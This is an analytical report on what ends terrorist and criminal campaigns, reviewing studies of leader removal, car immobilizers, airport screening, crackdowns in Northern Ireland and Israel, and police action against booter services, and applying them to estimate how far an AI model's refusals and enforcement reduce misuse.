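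Price thought two years was too strict a test, and compared it to judging chemotherapy by its side effects. He studied 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008, covering 204 cases in which a state or someone else killed or captured a leader. He measured the time from each group's first attack to its last, and counted a group as ended after two years without another attack. He found that losing a leader significantly raised a group's chance of ending. According to ASIS International's *the end of terror* (2013), he also found that the loss had a greater effect the earlier it happened, and that even a leader's natural death could end a group.

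Suppose a group would have lasted 12 years with its leader in place, but police arrest him in the third year and the group ends in the seventh. The arrest failed by Jordan's test because the group still existed two years later, but it worked by Price's because the group ended five years sooner than it otherwise would have.

Groups that collapse early also distort Jordan's comparison. The police need time to find a leader, so a group that collapses in its first few months will usually still have one. This makes groups that keep their leaders look more likely to collapse. Price's method, which the Belfer Center notes comes from medical research, can avoid this distortion by counting a group as having lost its leader only from the date of the loss.

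Timing can also make arrests look more effective than they are, because governments may catch leaders when they are already winning. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, addressed this by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones, on the theory that luck often decides which attempts succeed. He studied 118 attempts in 90 campaigns against insurgents. When an attempt succeeded, the war was more likely to end, the government was more likely to win, and insurgents attacked less often and less intensely. The comparison is clever, but a narrow escape may itself change how a group behaves. The study also covers only insurgencies, which tend to be much larger than the typical group in the RAND data.

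Price's and Johnston's studies are the better designed, and together they make it likely that removing leaders shortens the average campaign, though the effect varies widely between groups. In 1966 police caught Vallières, the closest the FLQ had to a chief theorist, yet other members bombed the stock exchange in 1969 and turned to kidnapping in 1970. Cronin found that groups that collapsed after losing a leader tended to be young and hierarchical, with a personality cult and no obvious successor. The FLQ, by contrast, was a loose set of cells. Cronin also found that arrest tends to work better than killing, as Richard English notes in his review for Alterman and colleagues. One likely reason is that prisoners give police information. Johnston credits information from captured leaders of Italy's Red Brigades with helping the police dismantle the rest of the group.

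### What the lists leave out

In *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, Phillips (2017) examined eight data sets and found that the share of terrorist groups gone within their first year ranged from 25% to 74%, with an average of 52%. Scholars had for years repeated a figure of 90%, which David Rapoport estimated in 1992, before anyone had global data. Jones and Libicki's list was among those with the lowest shares, all under 30%. The shorter lists probably miss short-lived, obscure groups, while the longer ones may count aliases and cells as separate groups.

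This could change the shares considerably. If Jones and Libicki missed 268 tiny groups that gave up unprompted, policing would account for 20% of complete endings instead of 40%. The 268 is hypothetical, but it is not unreasonably large, since Phillips describes lists with more than 2,400 groups.

Price deliberately excluded minor groups, generally requiring at least four attacks and one death. This was sensible for his question about serious groups, since some databases include a German group whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at the Interior Ministry. But the rule also removes most people who attacked once and then decided to stop, and they are among the best evidence on what makes attackers stop. No list includes people who planned an attack but never carried it out.

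It is also hard to say when a group has ended. The FALN, a Salvadoran guerrilla group, merged into a larger alliance in 1980 and kept fighting. Price dated its end to 1991, when the alliance made peace, but someone tracking only the name would choose 1980. The same problem affects much larger movements. Clarke and Broekaert (2026) observe in *25 Years After 9/11* that the jihadi movement outlived its founding generation by dispersing into affiliates. The book's preface puts al-Qaeda at about 400 armed men in September 2001 and, citing American intelligence, at 15,000 to 28,000 members today. Price's finding that losing leaders shortens a group's life could hold for most groups and still be a poor guide to al-Qaeda.

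Causes are even harder to establish. Jones and Libicki present the FLQ as a success for policing, because surveillance and informers led to arrests from late 1970 to 1972. But in the same two years the public recoiled from Laporte's murder, several members went into exile, and the Parti Québécois offered a legal route to independence. The dates alone can't show how much each of these contributed. Cronin criticized a rival count of 232 groups for giving each group a single cause and attributing 30.6% of the endings to the loss of leaders, which usually accompanies other problems. Her criticism also applies to Jones and Libicki, who acknowledge that endings typically have several causes but used their judgement to choose the most important one.

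Sometimes the basic facts are in doubt. A Canadian inquiry found that the federal police had written a communiqué in the FLQ's name in 1971. John Schindler, another of the reviewers in Alterman and colleagues, raises a more serious possibility about Algeria in the 1990s: the authorities may have carried out much of the worst violence to discredit the Armed Islamic Group. If so, they were partly responsible for a loss of public support that looks like the group's own doing.

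The best-supported finding is that terrorist groups rarely win, which two separately built lists both show. There is also fairly good evidence that arrests and quiet abandonment are important in ending small groups in rich countries. The exact split between the two is less certain, so 40% is not a reliable figure to use in a threat model for the chance that policing will end a group.

### From groups to people with AI

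Most of the inhibiting conditions in this record depend on other people. A group that uses AI but still needs recruits, donors and hiding places remains exposed to all of these conditions, while someone who works alone needs far fewer people. Because Price was studying organisations, he excluded lone attackers such as Theodore Kaczynski, so his results don't show how lone attackers stop.

A smaller group is less likely to contain an informer. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of going to the police in any year. A group of ten has a 60% chance of getting through the year without an informer. If AI does the work of seven members, the remaining three have an 86% chance. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) likewise argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that AI offers the adaptable guidance of a human adviser together with the secrecy of working alone. They judge it likely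 to raise both the attempt rate and the success rate of catastrophic terrorism, but caution that this implies nothing about the size of the increases. They also expect the physical work of an attack to remain a major barrier.

Terrorism was becoming less formally organised before AI had much to do with it. The Atlantic Council's *The state of terrorism, 25 years after 9/11* (2026) describes people who radicalise online and act with little formal direction. One contributor expects AI agents to let small cells run operations that used to need a larger organisation.

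The constraint can still apply to someone acting alone. Kaczynski's brother recognised his writing and told the FBI. But a relative has to notice something, and someone who has spent three months with a chatbot may show few signs of their plans. The average group in Cronin's data lasted about eight years, long enough for supporters to tire and members to fall out. A single attack planned over a few months may be finished before either happens.

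Profit-seeking criminals have customers and victims where a terrorist group has supporters, so public disgust does them little harm. They also replace their leaders easily, because making money doesn't require a leader who inspires belief in a cause. Price cites a leaked American customs report which found that removing cartel bosses had no effect on the drug trade. A fall in violence does not necessarily mean that criminal groups are weakening. CTC Sentinel's *From the Editors* (2026) reports that violence by armed groups in Mexico fell by 19% in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but that in some states the drop probably reflects criminals adapting. A fraud ring that loses its founder is more likely to behave like a cartel than like the Red Army Faction, although its members can still inform on one another.

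An analyst should therefore give organised groups and lone individuals separate attempt rates. If groups would make half of all attempts at some kind of attack without the fear of losing support, and that fear cuts their attempts by 60%, total attempts fall by 30%. If AI helps so many individuals that groups would make only a fifth of attempts without that fear, the total falls by just 12%, even though the fear affects groups as strongly as before.

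The end of a campaign is also weak evidence about the future of its methods. The FLQ moved from bombs to kidnapping while its campaign was still going, and other groups used both long after it had stopped. Police could arrest every member of a voice-cloning ring while the technique spread to many other rings, or a terrorist group could try a chatbot, find it useless and go back to guns. To estimate AI misuse, an analyst needs the number of attempts and the share of them that use AI. Neither Jones and Libicki nor Price coded the tools that groups used, so their data can help only with the number of attempts.

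## Field evaluations of making crime harder to commit

When a terrorist campaign ends, several things have usually changed at once, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate. The effect of a single condition is easier to see when a government or manufacturer makes an act harder on a known date and the number of people who want to commit it presumably stays about the same. Changes to gas supplies, cars and airports have provided such tests.

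The classic field evaluation concerns suicide rather than crime. In the 1960s and 1970s, British gas suppliers replaced highly toxic coal gas with much less toxic natural gas. *Situational measures and mechanisms* describes Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew's (1988) study of suicides in England and Wales from 1958 to 1977. Deaths from domestic gas nearly disappeared, and the total number of suicides fell substantially. In Birmingham, gas deaths fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, which accounted for almost all of the decline in the city's overall suicide rate.

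Other things that affect suicide may also have changed over those years, and some people probably did turn to other means. But many evidently did not, even though nearly everyone still had other means available.

### Car thieves and older cars

Securing some cars may not reduce total thefts when plenty of easy targets remain. From January 1971, manufacturers fitted steering-column locks to all new cars in England. In a London comparison from the same textbook, thefts of new cars fell 76%, from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973. But thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, so the total went from 917 to 918. The total might have risen more without the locks, but counting only new cars would have made the locks seem a great success.

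The electronic immobilizer, which prevents the engine from starting without a code from the right key, did much better. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the rule as a natural experiment in the Netherlands. Because the rule depended on when a car was made and not on how attractive it was to thieves, they could compare thefts of cars built before and after the change. They estimated that the device cut the overall risk of car theft by about 50% on average between 1995 and 2008, even after counting extra thefts of unprotected older cars. They found no sign that thieves had moved to motorcycles. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, cites a lower figure of 40% from the version van Ours and Vollaard published in 2016.

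Timing probably explains part of the contrast with steering locks. The London figures come from only two years after the locks became standard, when most cars on the road would still have lacked them. Farrell expects displacement to older cars to shrink as owners scrap those cars. Twenty years after immobilizers first appeared, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one.

In the United States, the vehicle theft rate fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020. Farrell compared car models that had immobilizers with a matched group that did not. The comparison used data on more than 140,000 thefts, according to the University of Leeds' *The Great American Car Crime Decline*. Thefts of the models with immobilizers fell by 80% relative to the others. He concludes that the immobilizer caused the national decline, which took decades because Americans replace only about 10% of their cars each year.

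There is very strong evidence that immobilizers protect the cars that have them. *The effectiveness of vehicle security devices* (Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley, 2011) found that thieves in Britain were up to 25 times less likely to steal a car with an immobilizer and central locking than one with no security. It is less clear whether immobilizers explain nearly all of the American decline in car theft. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of American cars had one by 2010. If all cars had been equally at risk and immobilizers prevented 80% of thefts of the cars that had them, total thefts would have fallen by just 27%. Farrell's explanation therefore requires the most frequently stolen models to have received immobilizers first, and he presents evidence that manufacturers started with those models. Other researchers have credited immobilizers with about half of the fall in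 England and Wales, and about half in Australia. Farrell disputes both estimates, arguing that they overlook immobilizers fitted before the law required them or added later to older cars.

In Britain, the device largely ended joyriding and other temporary theft, while theft for resale or parts continued at a lower level. Van Ours and Vollaard report that thieves at first had to get the key, and that some found a way to defeat the electronics only after about ten years. Even then, it took preparation and technical knowledge, which stopped casual thieves.

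Protection can also fail because a weakness becomes widely known. Many Kia and Hyundai cars sold in the United States had no immobilizer, and thefts soared after videos showing how to steal them spread online. *What the Kia-Hyundai Crime Wave Tells Us About the Long-Term Decline* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats the episode as the immobilizer story in reverse. The cars had been just as easy to steal before the videos appeared, but they had been protected because few people knew about the weakness.

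### Hijackers and metal detectors

In 1969 there were 39 attempts to hijack flights leaving American airports, and in 1970 there were 64 on flights from elsewhere. Many of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. Others wanted money, especially after November 1971, when a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and vanished. In January 1973 American airports installed metal detectors. The next month regulators required police at every passenger checkpoint, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. In all of 1973 there were only two attempts to hijack flights from American airports.

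Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, analysed 826 attempts around the world up to 1985. They estimated how soon each attempt followed the one before, allowing for the long-term trend, the hijackers' motives and any recent run of successes. Their results imply that the measures of early 1973 cut the rate of new attempts by about 61% worldwide and 80% for flights from the United States. The estimated chance of success for a hijacking from an American airport also dropped, from 30% to 5%. These changes correspond to a lower *a* and a higher *s* in the formula for rare attacks.

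Because the three measures came within about a month of each other, the data cannot show how much the metal detectors did alone. An earlier order for tighter screening, in January 1972, had not reduced hijackings from American airports. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers were more likely to know about metal detectors and police, which anyone could see, than about the earlier screening. The earlier order may also have been weaker, because it let airlines choose between several methods.

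Stopping one hijacking may also have prevented others. Dugan and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Robert Holden, who found that each successful American hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful one for extortion led to two. Failed attempts did not lead to more. If Holden is right, a rise in *s* lowers *a* some weeks later, even among people who know nothing about the new security.

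The most quoted finding of Dugan and colleagues is that the measures reduced hijackings by ordinary criminals but not by terrorists. The estimated fall was 63% for non-terrorists and 47% for terrorists. The second figure was not statistically significant, because only 123 attempts were by terrorists, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of three-quarters to a small rise. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is only weak evidence that terrorists respond less, and the result does not prove that screening has no effect on them.

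*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) describes a new wave of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, after some hijackers adapted by switching to weapons or threats that metal detectors could not pick up. There were 20 attempts on flights from American airports in 1980, half the 1969 peak but far more than the two in 1973.

### What terrorists did instead

A terrorist who cannot hijack an airliner may take hostages somewhere else. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tested for this substitution using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It predicted the number of each type of attack from past counts of all types, then tested whether the counts shifted when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations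 rose. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other complicated operations.

The attacks that replaced the prevented ones could do more harm. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did. They also describe a similar shift after the United States fortified its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, when terrorists attacked embassy grounds less often and diplomats outside them more often.

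CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, summarises a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about six in each period studied and other attacks rose by nearly seven, with no significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from the same years, 1968 to 1988, so together they provide weaker confirmation than five independent studies would. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

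These results are also hard to reconcile with those of Dugan and colleagues, because if screening had little effect on terrorist hijackings, it blocked few terrorists who could then take up kidnapping. The two teams may have counted different people. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain that their definition of international terrorism includes forcing an American flight to Cuba for political reasons, such as seeking asylum. Hijackers who only wanted to reach Cuba had no reason to kidnap diplomats instead. Some of the fall in hijackings and some of the rise in kidnappings may therefore have involved different people, and the one-for-one match could be partly a coincidence. The embassy evidence still makes it likely that organised groups switched to some extent.

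### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have looked for displacement in many more settings and have usually found less of it. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many of these checked for several kinds of displacement or looked in more than one place, which gave over 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of these observations, and diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls outside the protected area or target, appeared in 27%. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009) breaks the figures down by type.

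| What offenders might change | Observations | Displacement seen | Diffusion of benefits seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of observations in which researchers saw any sign that crime had moved, whether one burglary or a hundred, not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the displacement to a neighbouring area with the size of the original gain in only 13 of the evaluations. In those, displacement was smaller than the gain on average, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

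Many of the studies were weak. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the reviewers recorded whatever looked consistent with displacement or diffusion, and that a few studies reported one or the other without giving any data. Guerette adds that some displacement goes undetected, because offenders may move to a place whose police share no figures, or take up a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Nearly half the observations concern movement to another place, which is the easiest kind for police to check. Only 49 concern a change of method, the closest parallel to a fraudster switching chatbots.

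### Why the two sets of findings differ

The people being blocked differed in motivation and resources. Guerette expects displacement when offenders are highly motivated, already know other targets or methods, and have other opportunities nearby. A casual shoplifter may meet none of these conditions. A terrorist group usually has trained members, money and a cause that outlasts any one plan, so it can spend months preparing a different attack.

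Hijackers and joyriders also had different alternatives. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that hijackings and other hostage-takings can both bring ransom, the release of prisoners and worldwide publicity. For a group that wants those things, a kidnapping is a close substitute. A joyrider who wants to drive a fast new car gets much less from a rusty old one.

The researchers also looked for displacement in different places. Someone evaluating a locked car park checks the surrounding streets and perhaps one or two related crimes. Enders and Sandler counted several kinds of attack across the world, so they were more likely to detect a distant shift, but also more likely to mistake an unrelated rise in kidnapping for one. Both sets of findings could be correct for the offenders studied, but neither provides a displacement rate that an analyst can safely apply to a new kind of crime.

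Clarke and Graeme Newman took the more hopeful view of terrorism in their 2006 book *Outsmarting the Terrorists*. They argued that terrorists, like burglars, depend on opportunities, and that governments should study the targets, weapons, tools and everyday conditions that make each kind of attack possible. A group that gives up hijacking has to learn another method, and may do it badly. The rise in kidnappings after 1973 suggests that this difficulty did not stop everyone. The rise does not show that the difficulty had no effect, because nobody knows how many hijackings the same groups would otherwise have attempted.

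Mass shootings are a harder test because many of the attackers are intensely motivated. *Situational Crime Prevention as a Harm Mitigation Policy for Active Shooter Incidents* (Greene-Colozzi and Freilich, 2024) examined 555 sites of such attacks in public places. Sites with stronger situational measures overall had fewer casualties, even when the attacker was highly motivated. Greene-Colozzi and Freilich present this result as a reply to the worry about displacement.

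The study addresses only part of that worry. All 555 sites had been attacked, so the comparison cannot show how many attackers good protection deterred or where they went instead. Well-protected sites may also differ in other ways, such as how crowded they are. The study does suggest that a barrier can be worth having even if it deters nobody. It is better evidence about how much damage an attack does than about how often attacks occur, so in a threat model it belongs in the separate term for harm per attack.

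### When blocking an opportunity lowers total harm

A short formula puts these considerations together:

$$\text{Harm prevented} = B\,(1 - d\,r\,h)$$

*B* is the number of blocked attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Of the people blocked, a share *d* try another way, and *r* is the chance that the new attempt succeeds. *h* is the harm done by a successful new attempt divided by the harm the original attack would have done. Total harm falls as long as *d* × *r* × *h* is less than 1.

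Suppose a measure blocks 20 hijackings, 80% of the hijackers turn to kidnapping, and 75% of those kidnappings succeed, for a total of 12. If a kidnapping does the same harm as a hijacking, the measure prevents harm equal to eight hijackings. If a kidnapping does twice the harm, the measure adds harm equal to four hijackings, and a count of successful attacks would be misleading because it would still fall from 20 to 12.

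The field studies suggest when each term is likely to be small. *d* is small when people act on impulse or will accept only one method. *r* is small when the alternative takes skill they lack, as it did for joyriders faced with an immobilizer. *h* is small when the remaining targets are less valuable or the remaining methods less destructive. Blocking can help even if only one term is small. Professional car thieves, for example, may be very willing to try again, but blocking them still helps if they usually fail.

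The formula leaves out three effects that can grow with time. A measure can reduce crime that it does not directly block, which is called diffusion of benefits, and a failed attack inspires fewer imitators than a successful one. But offenders also learn to get around the measure, so an estimate made in its first year may be too generous by the fifth. The Dutch study is a partial exception, because the number of unprotected cars was falling even as thieves were learning.

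### A refusal when an open-weight model is available

The same reasoning applies to a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and trains it to refuse harmful requests, even though anyone can download an open-weight model that will answer them. The refusals would be pointless only if nearly everyone switched to the open model and it served them just as well.

The figures below are invented, and they assume that a successful attack does the same harm whichever model the attacker uses.

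| Person whom the hosted model refuses | Tries an open model (*d*) | Then succeeds (*r*) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acting on a passing impulse | 20% | 80% | 84% |
| A professional fraudster | 90% | 90% | 19% |
| A novice who needs expert guidance, with a weak open model | 90% | 10% | 91% |
| The same novice, with a strong open model | 90% | 70% | 37% |

An impulsive user refused by a hosted model resembles the casual shoplifter. Downloading and setting up an open model is not difficult, but it takes some time and a decision to go on, and many people will drop the idea. An open model that writes convincing emails serves the professional fraudster about as well as a hosted model that writes slightly better ones, so the refusal does little to protect his victims.

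Novices are the most important case for catastrophic harms, and the effect of a hosted model's refusal on them depends almost entirely on how good the open model is. An analyst estimating that effect should therefore test the best open model on the same task, as well as count how often the hosted model refuses. The refusal prevents most of the harm if the open model makes mistakes that a novice cannot spot. If the open model is good enough for the task, the refusal will mainly stop people who were not very determined, even if the hosted model is much more capable.

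Displacement to older cars fades as owners scrap them, but copies of a published AI model remain available, and developers keep releasing better models, so the substitute for a hosted model improves over time. The novice in the table can therefore move from the third row to the fourth without any change in the hosted model. A refusal may then have only delayed an attack. The delay still has some value if people use it to prepare defences, or if the would-be attacker loses interest or gets caught in the meantime.

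The car studies offer one reason for optimism. Manufacturers fitted immobilizers to the most frequently stolen models first, and thefts seem to have fallen well before most cars had one. Developers of open-weight models could likewise focus on the few abilities that would do the most damage, for example by leaving dangerous biological information out of the training data. If that made the open model worse at those tasks, it would lower *r* for the novice without making the model less useful to most other people. The comparison holds only if the protection is hard to undo. A car thief had to defeat the immobilizer on each car, whereas one skilled person who restores a missing ability to an open model can share the altered copy with everyone.

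Displacement of this kind would also be hard to measure. A company can see when suspicious requests to its own model decline, but it cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. It therefore could not tell from its records whether those users had given up or switched to running a model themselves.

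## Studies of punishment, policing and conciliation

Car immobilizers and metal detectors mostly make an act fail. Police and courts deter offenders mainly through the prospect of getting caught and punished. For ordinary crime, the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of getting caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". The institute, which is the US Justice Department's research agency, drew the document from a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin.

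### Certainty and severity

Nagin's *Deterrence*, a later version of the review, identifies five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Three found no deterrent effect. One examined Richmond, Virginia, where federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records, with little effect. The other two followed young people past the age at which adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. Neither found a clear drop in crime, although young men in one study did realise that stealing a car had become more likely to get them jailed.

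The other two studies did find an effect. Californians with two convictions for serious felonies, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with only one. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay gave them a strong reason to pay. Nagin concludes that adding years to an already long sentence deters little, but a short jail stay can deter a good deal if it is nearly certain.

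The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes mostly from changes in the number of police on the street. Simple comparisons between cities are misleading because places with more crime also hire more police, so researchers look for changes in policing unrelated to the crime rate. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, and robbery rose sharply. In Washington in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall apparently rose by half whenever the government raised its terrorism alert, and crime there fell. In a randomised trial, doubling patrols at the worst addresses and street corners cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

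Certainty probably matters so much partly because arrest itself brings some of the penalty. Family and friends find out, and the person may lose a job, whatever a judge decides later. Suppose a man would pay $100,000 to avoid the disgrace and another $100,000 to avoid prison. Doubling his chance of arrest doubles the whole expected penalty, but doubling the sentence raises it by only about half. So even someone who simply multiplies probability by penalty, as in the rule *pB* > *E* + *qF*, could care more about certainty than severity. The disgrace will be smaller for a fraudster whose neighbours don't mind him defrauding foreigners.

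Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", by being present where someone might otherwise commit a crime. He found little evidence that they deter by solving crimes afterwards. Answering calls faster does not seem to produce more arrests, usually because the offender has left, and better detective work probably adds little to the risk of arrest either. This weakens the hope that records kept by AI companies will deter misuse, since such records are most obviously useful to detectives. The Danish case is a further reason for caution. Fraud rose much less than robbery when the police disappeared, so most of what held fraud back was apparently something other than police presence.

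### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

Terrorists may respond to punishment differently from burglars, because they claim to act for a wider public that a crackdown can anger. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) tested whether six British measures lowered or raised the risk of republican attacks between 1969 and 1992.

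They used a Cox proportional hazard model, a standard tool in medicine for studying how long patients survive. The hazard is the chance that the next attack comes today, given that it has not come yet. In its simplest form the model is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

Here *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the hazard without the measure, *t* days after the last attack, and *x* is 0 before the measure begins and 1 afterwards. The measure therefore multiplies the hazard by *e*<sup>*β*</sup>. If attacks had been coming at a steady rate, on average every six days, and the multiplier were 2, they would then come every three days on average. The method uses the gap between each attack and the next, so it loses less information than monthly totals do. It also makes no assumption about the shape of *h*<sub>0</sub>, which is useful because attacks often come in bursts.

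LaFree and colleagues found more support for backlash than for deterrence. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, attacks became more likely after three of the measures:

- internment, in which the authorities detained nearly 2,000 suspects;
- a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals and handing security to the local police;
- the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar.

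Two measures had no clear effect. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, led to fewer attacks.

Motorman fits Nagin's idea of sentinels, since it put soldiers where the attacks were happening. But it took place in the summer of 1972, the bloodiest year of the conflict, and violence might have eased somewhat anyway. The same problem can make internment look more harmful than it was. Governments tend to bring in harsh measures while a conflict is getting worse, so a measure can appear to have caused an escalation that was already under way. The model cannot fully separate a measure's effect from whatever else changed at about the same time.

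A University of Maryland thesis, *Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive?*, applied the same method to 3,328 attacks by Northern Irish groups over the same years. In five of six cases, at least one group became more active after the government acted. This is an easier test to pass, because with several groups and six measures a few increases would turn up by chance. Laura Dugan also supervised the thesis, so it is not a fully independent check. Together, the two analyses make it hard to believe that tough British measures reliably reduced attacks, but they are weaker evidence for the size of any one measure's effect.

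### Punishment and concessions in Israel

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, start from a gap in the theory of rational choice. An offender compares what he expects from the crime with what he expects from leaving it alone, yet governments work almost entirely on the first. In the rule for when an offender goes ahead, this adds a term:

$$pB > E + qF + R$$

*R* is what he expects to gain by holding back, such as a share in a peace settlement. A government can raise the right-hand side by punishing more or offering more. The offer has to be believable, because a reward he does not expect to receive adds nothing to *R*.

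To compare the two approaches, Dugan and Chenoweth used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles from June 1987 to December 2004 for Israeli government actions towards Palestinians and other groups. About 30% of the software's results contained errors, which research assistants corrected by hand. The corrected data covered 6,070 actions, mostly towards Palestinians, rated on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. For example, lifting a curfew counted as conciliatory and imposing one as repressive. Data on 1,208 Palestinian attacks on Israeli targets came from a separate database, which had no data for 1993 because that year's records had been lost.

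They then estimated how the number of attacks in one month varied with Israel's actions in the month before. They also controlled for the number of attacks in each of the previous four months. Otherwise, if a wave of bombings provoked reprisals and then continued, the reprisals would seem to have caused the later bombings.

Over the whole period, repression had no statistically clear relationship with later attacks. The results differed between the first intifada (Palestinian uprising), the quieter years after the Oslo peace accords, and the second intifada.

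| Period | Attacks a month | Repressive actions a month | Conciliatory actions a month | After more repression | After more conciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intifada, 1987–1993 | 7.7 | 14.4 | 4.0 | No clear change | More attacks up to about 7 actions, then a decline |
| Oslo years, 1993–2000 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 10.2 | No clear change | More attacks up to about 12 actions, then a decline |
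| Second intifada, 2000–2004 | 7.8 | 29.9 | 8.1 | More attacks | Fewer attacks |

The effects in the second intifada were large. Dugan and Chenoweth estimate that five extra conciliatory actions in a month were followed by about 24% fewer attacks the next month, and 14 extra repressive actions by about 34% more. The number of actions of each kind normally varied by roughly that much from month to month. Both effects came mainly from actions that affected Palestinians in general, such as curfews or plans to withdraw troops, rather than from actions aimed at particular suspects.

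Dugan and Chenoweth's conclusion that conciliation generally reduced terrorism is too generous for the earlier periods. For the first intifada, predicted attacks start to fall at about seven conciliatory actions a month, but they stay above the level for a month with none until about 15. Israel averaged four. For the Oslo years, predicted attacks stay above that level until about 25 actions, and Israel averaged ten. So in nearly every month of those two periods, the model predicts more attacks than it would have with no conciliatory actions. A government already taking a dozen such actions a month could still expect fewer attacks if it took 20. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that a handful of gestures looked insincere to the Palestinian public and encouraged armed groups to push for more.

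Cause and effect remain uncertain even for the second intifada. An army that hears of planned attacks may carry out more raids, and ministers may offer talks when they expect a quiet month. Either would produce the predicted pattern of attacks without the policy having caused it, and adjusting for past attacks removes only part of this problem. Every month also contained at least one repressive act, so the data cannot show what would have happened if Israel had stopped. Dugan and Chenoweth still favour punishing people who break the law.

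Other studies they review suggest that the choice of target matters. During the second intifada, suicide attacks fell after Israel demolished the homes of bombers' families and rose sharply after it demolished houses as a precaution. But in Chechnya, indiscriminate violence by the state seems to have cut insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months. Broad repression therefore risks a backlash, but does not always cause one.

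### Enforcement that can make things worse

A threat model that treats enforcement as always helpful will usually let it lower the attempt rate, *a*, or raise the share of attempts that something stops, *s*. Backlash works through *w*, the share of people who want to do the harm. Suppose a crackdown cuts *a* by 10% and raises *s* from 50% to 60%. The expected number of successful attacks then falls by 28%. But if the crackdown also makes 39% more people willing, the gain disappears, and if it makes 50% more willing, attacks end up 8% higher than before. (This assumes that the new people are as able and determined as the old.)

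An increase of 39% seems plausible given how small the starting number is. If one person in 100,000 was willing before, backlash would have to make only about four more people in every million willing, a change too small for any opinion poll to detect.

Analysts should therefore allow for the possibility that enforcement increases misuse rather than reducing it, at least for groups with public support. This risk looks much smaller for fraud, because few people will take up voice cloning out of anger at a fraudster's arrest. Prison may still increase reoffending, since a review by Nagin and others found that offenders are about as likely to commit further crimes after prison as after a non-custodial penalty, or slightly more likely.

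### Police against attack-for-hire services

Cybercrime is a closer parallel to AI misuse, and there is unusually good data on one illegal market, the market for "booter" services. For typically $10 to $20 a month, these services launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Like a chatbot, a booter gives unskilled people an ability they would otherwise lack. Police believe that most of the customers are minors, who may want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Many customers wrongly think the services are legal.

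In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how attacks changed after police action between 2014 and 2019. They recorded victims using decoy machines that attackers tried to exploit, and compared weekly attacks with the normal seasonal trend. From late 2017 they also collected the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. Booters have a reason to inflate these totals, but the large drops came at the same times in both sets of data.

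*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two later waves of takedowns, using similar data plus records of visits to the seized sites. The table combines both teams' results.

| Action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Well-publicised court cases and sentences | No consistent effect | None |
| Takedowns of single services | A significant fall | Short |
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market, October 2016 | A significant fall | 13 weeks worldwide, longer in some countries |
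| Warning adverts in Britain, December 2017 to June 2018 | British attacks stopped growing while attacks elsewhere rose | About six months, ending soon after the adverts |
| 15 web addresses seized and three operators arrested, December 2018 | Down by a third | At least ten weeks |
| 49 addresses seized, with arrests and decoy sites, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About six weeks at most |
| 13 addresses seized, May 2023 | Minimal | None clear |

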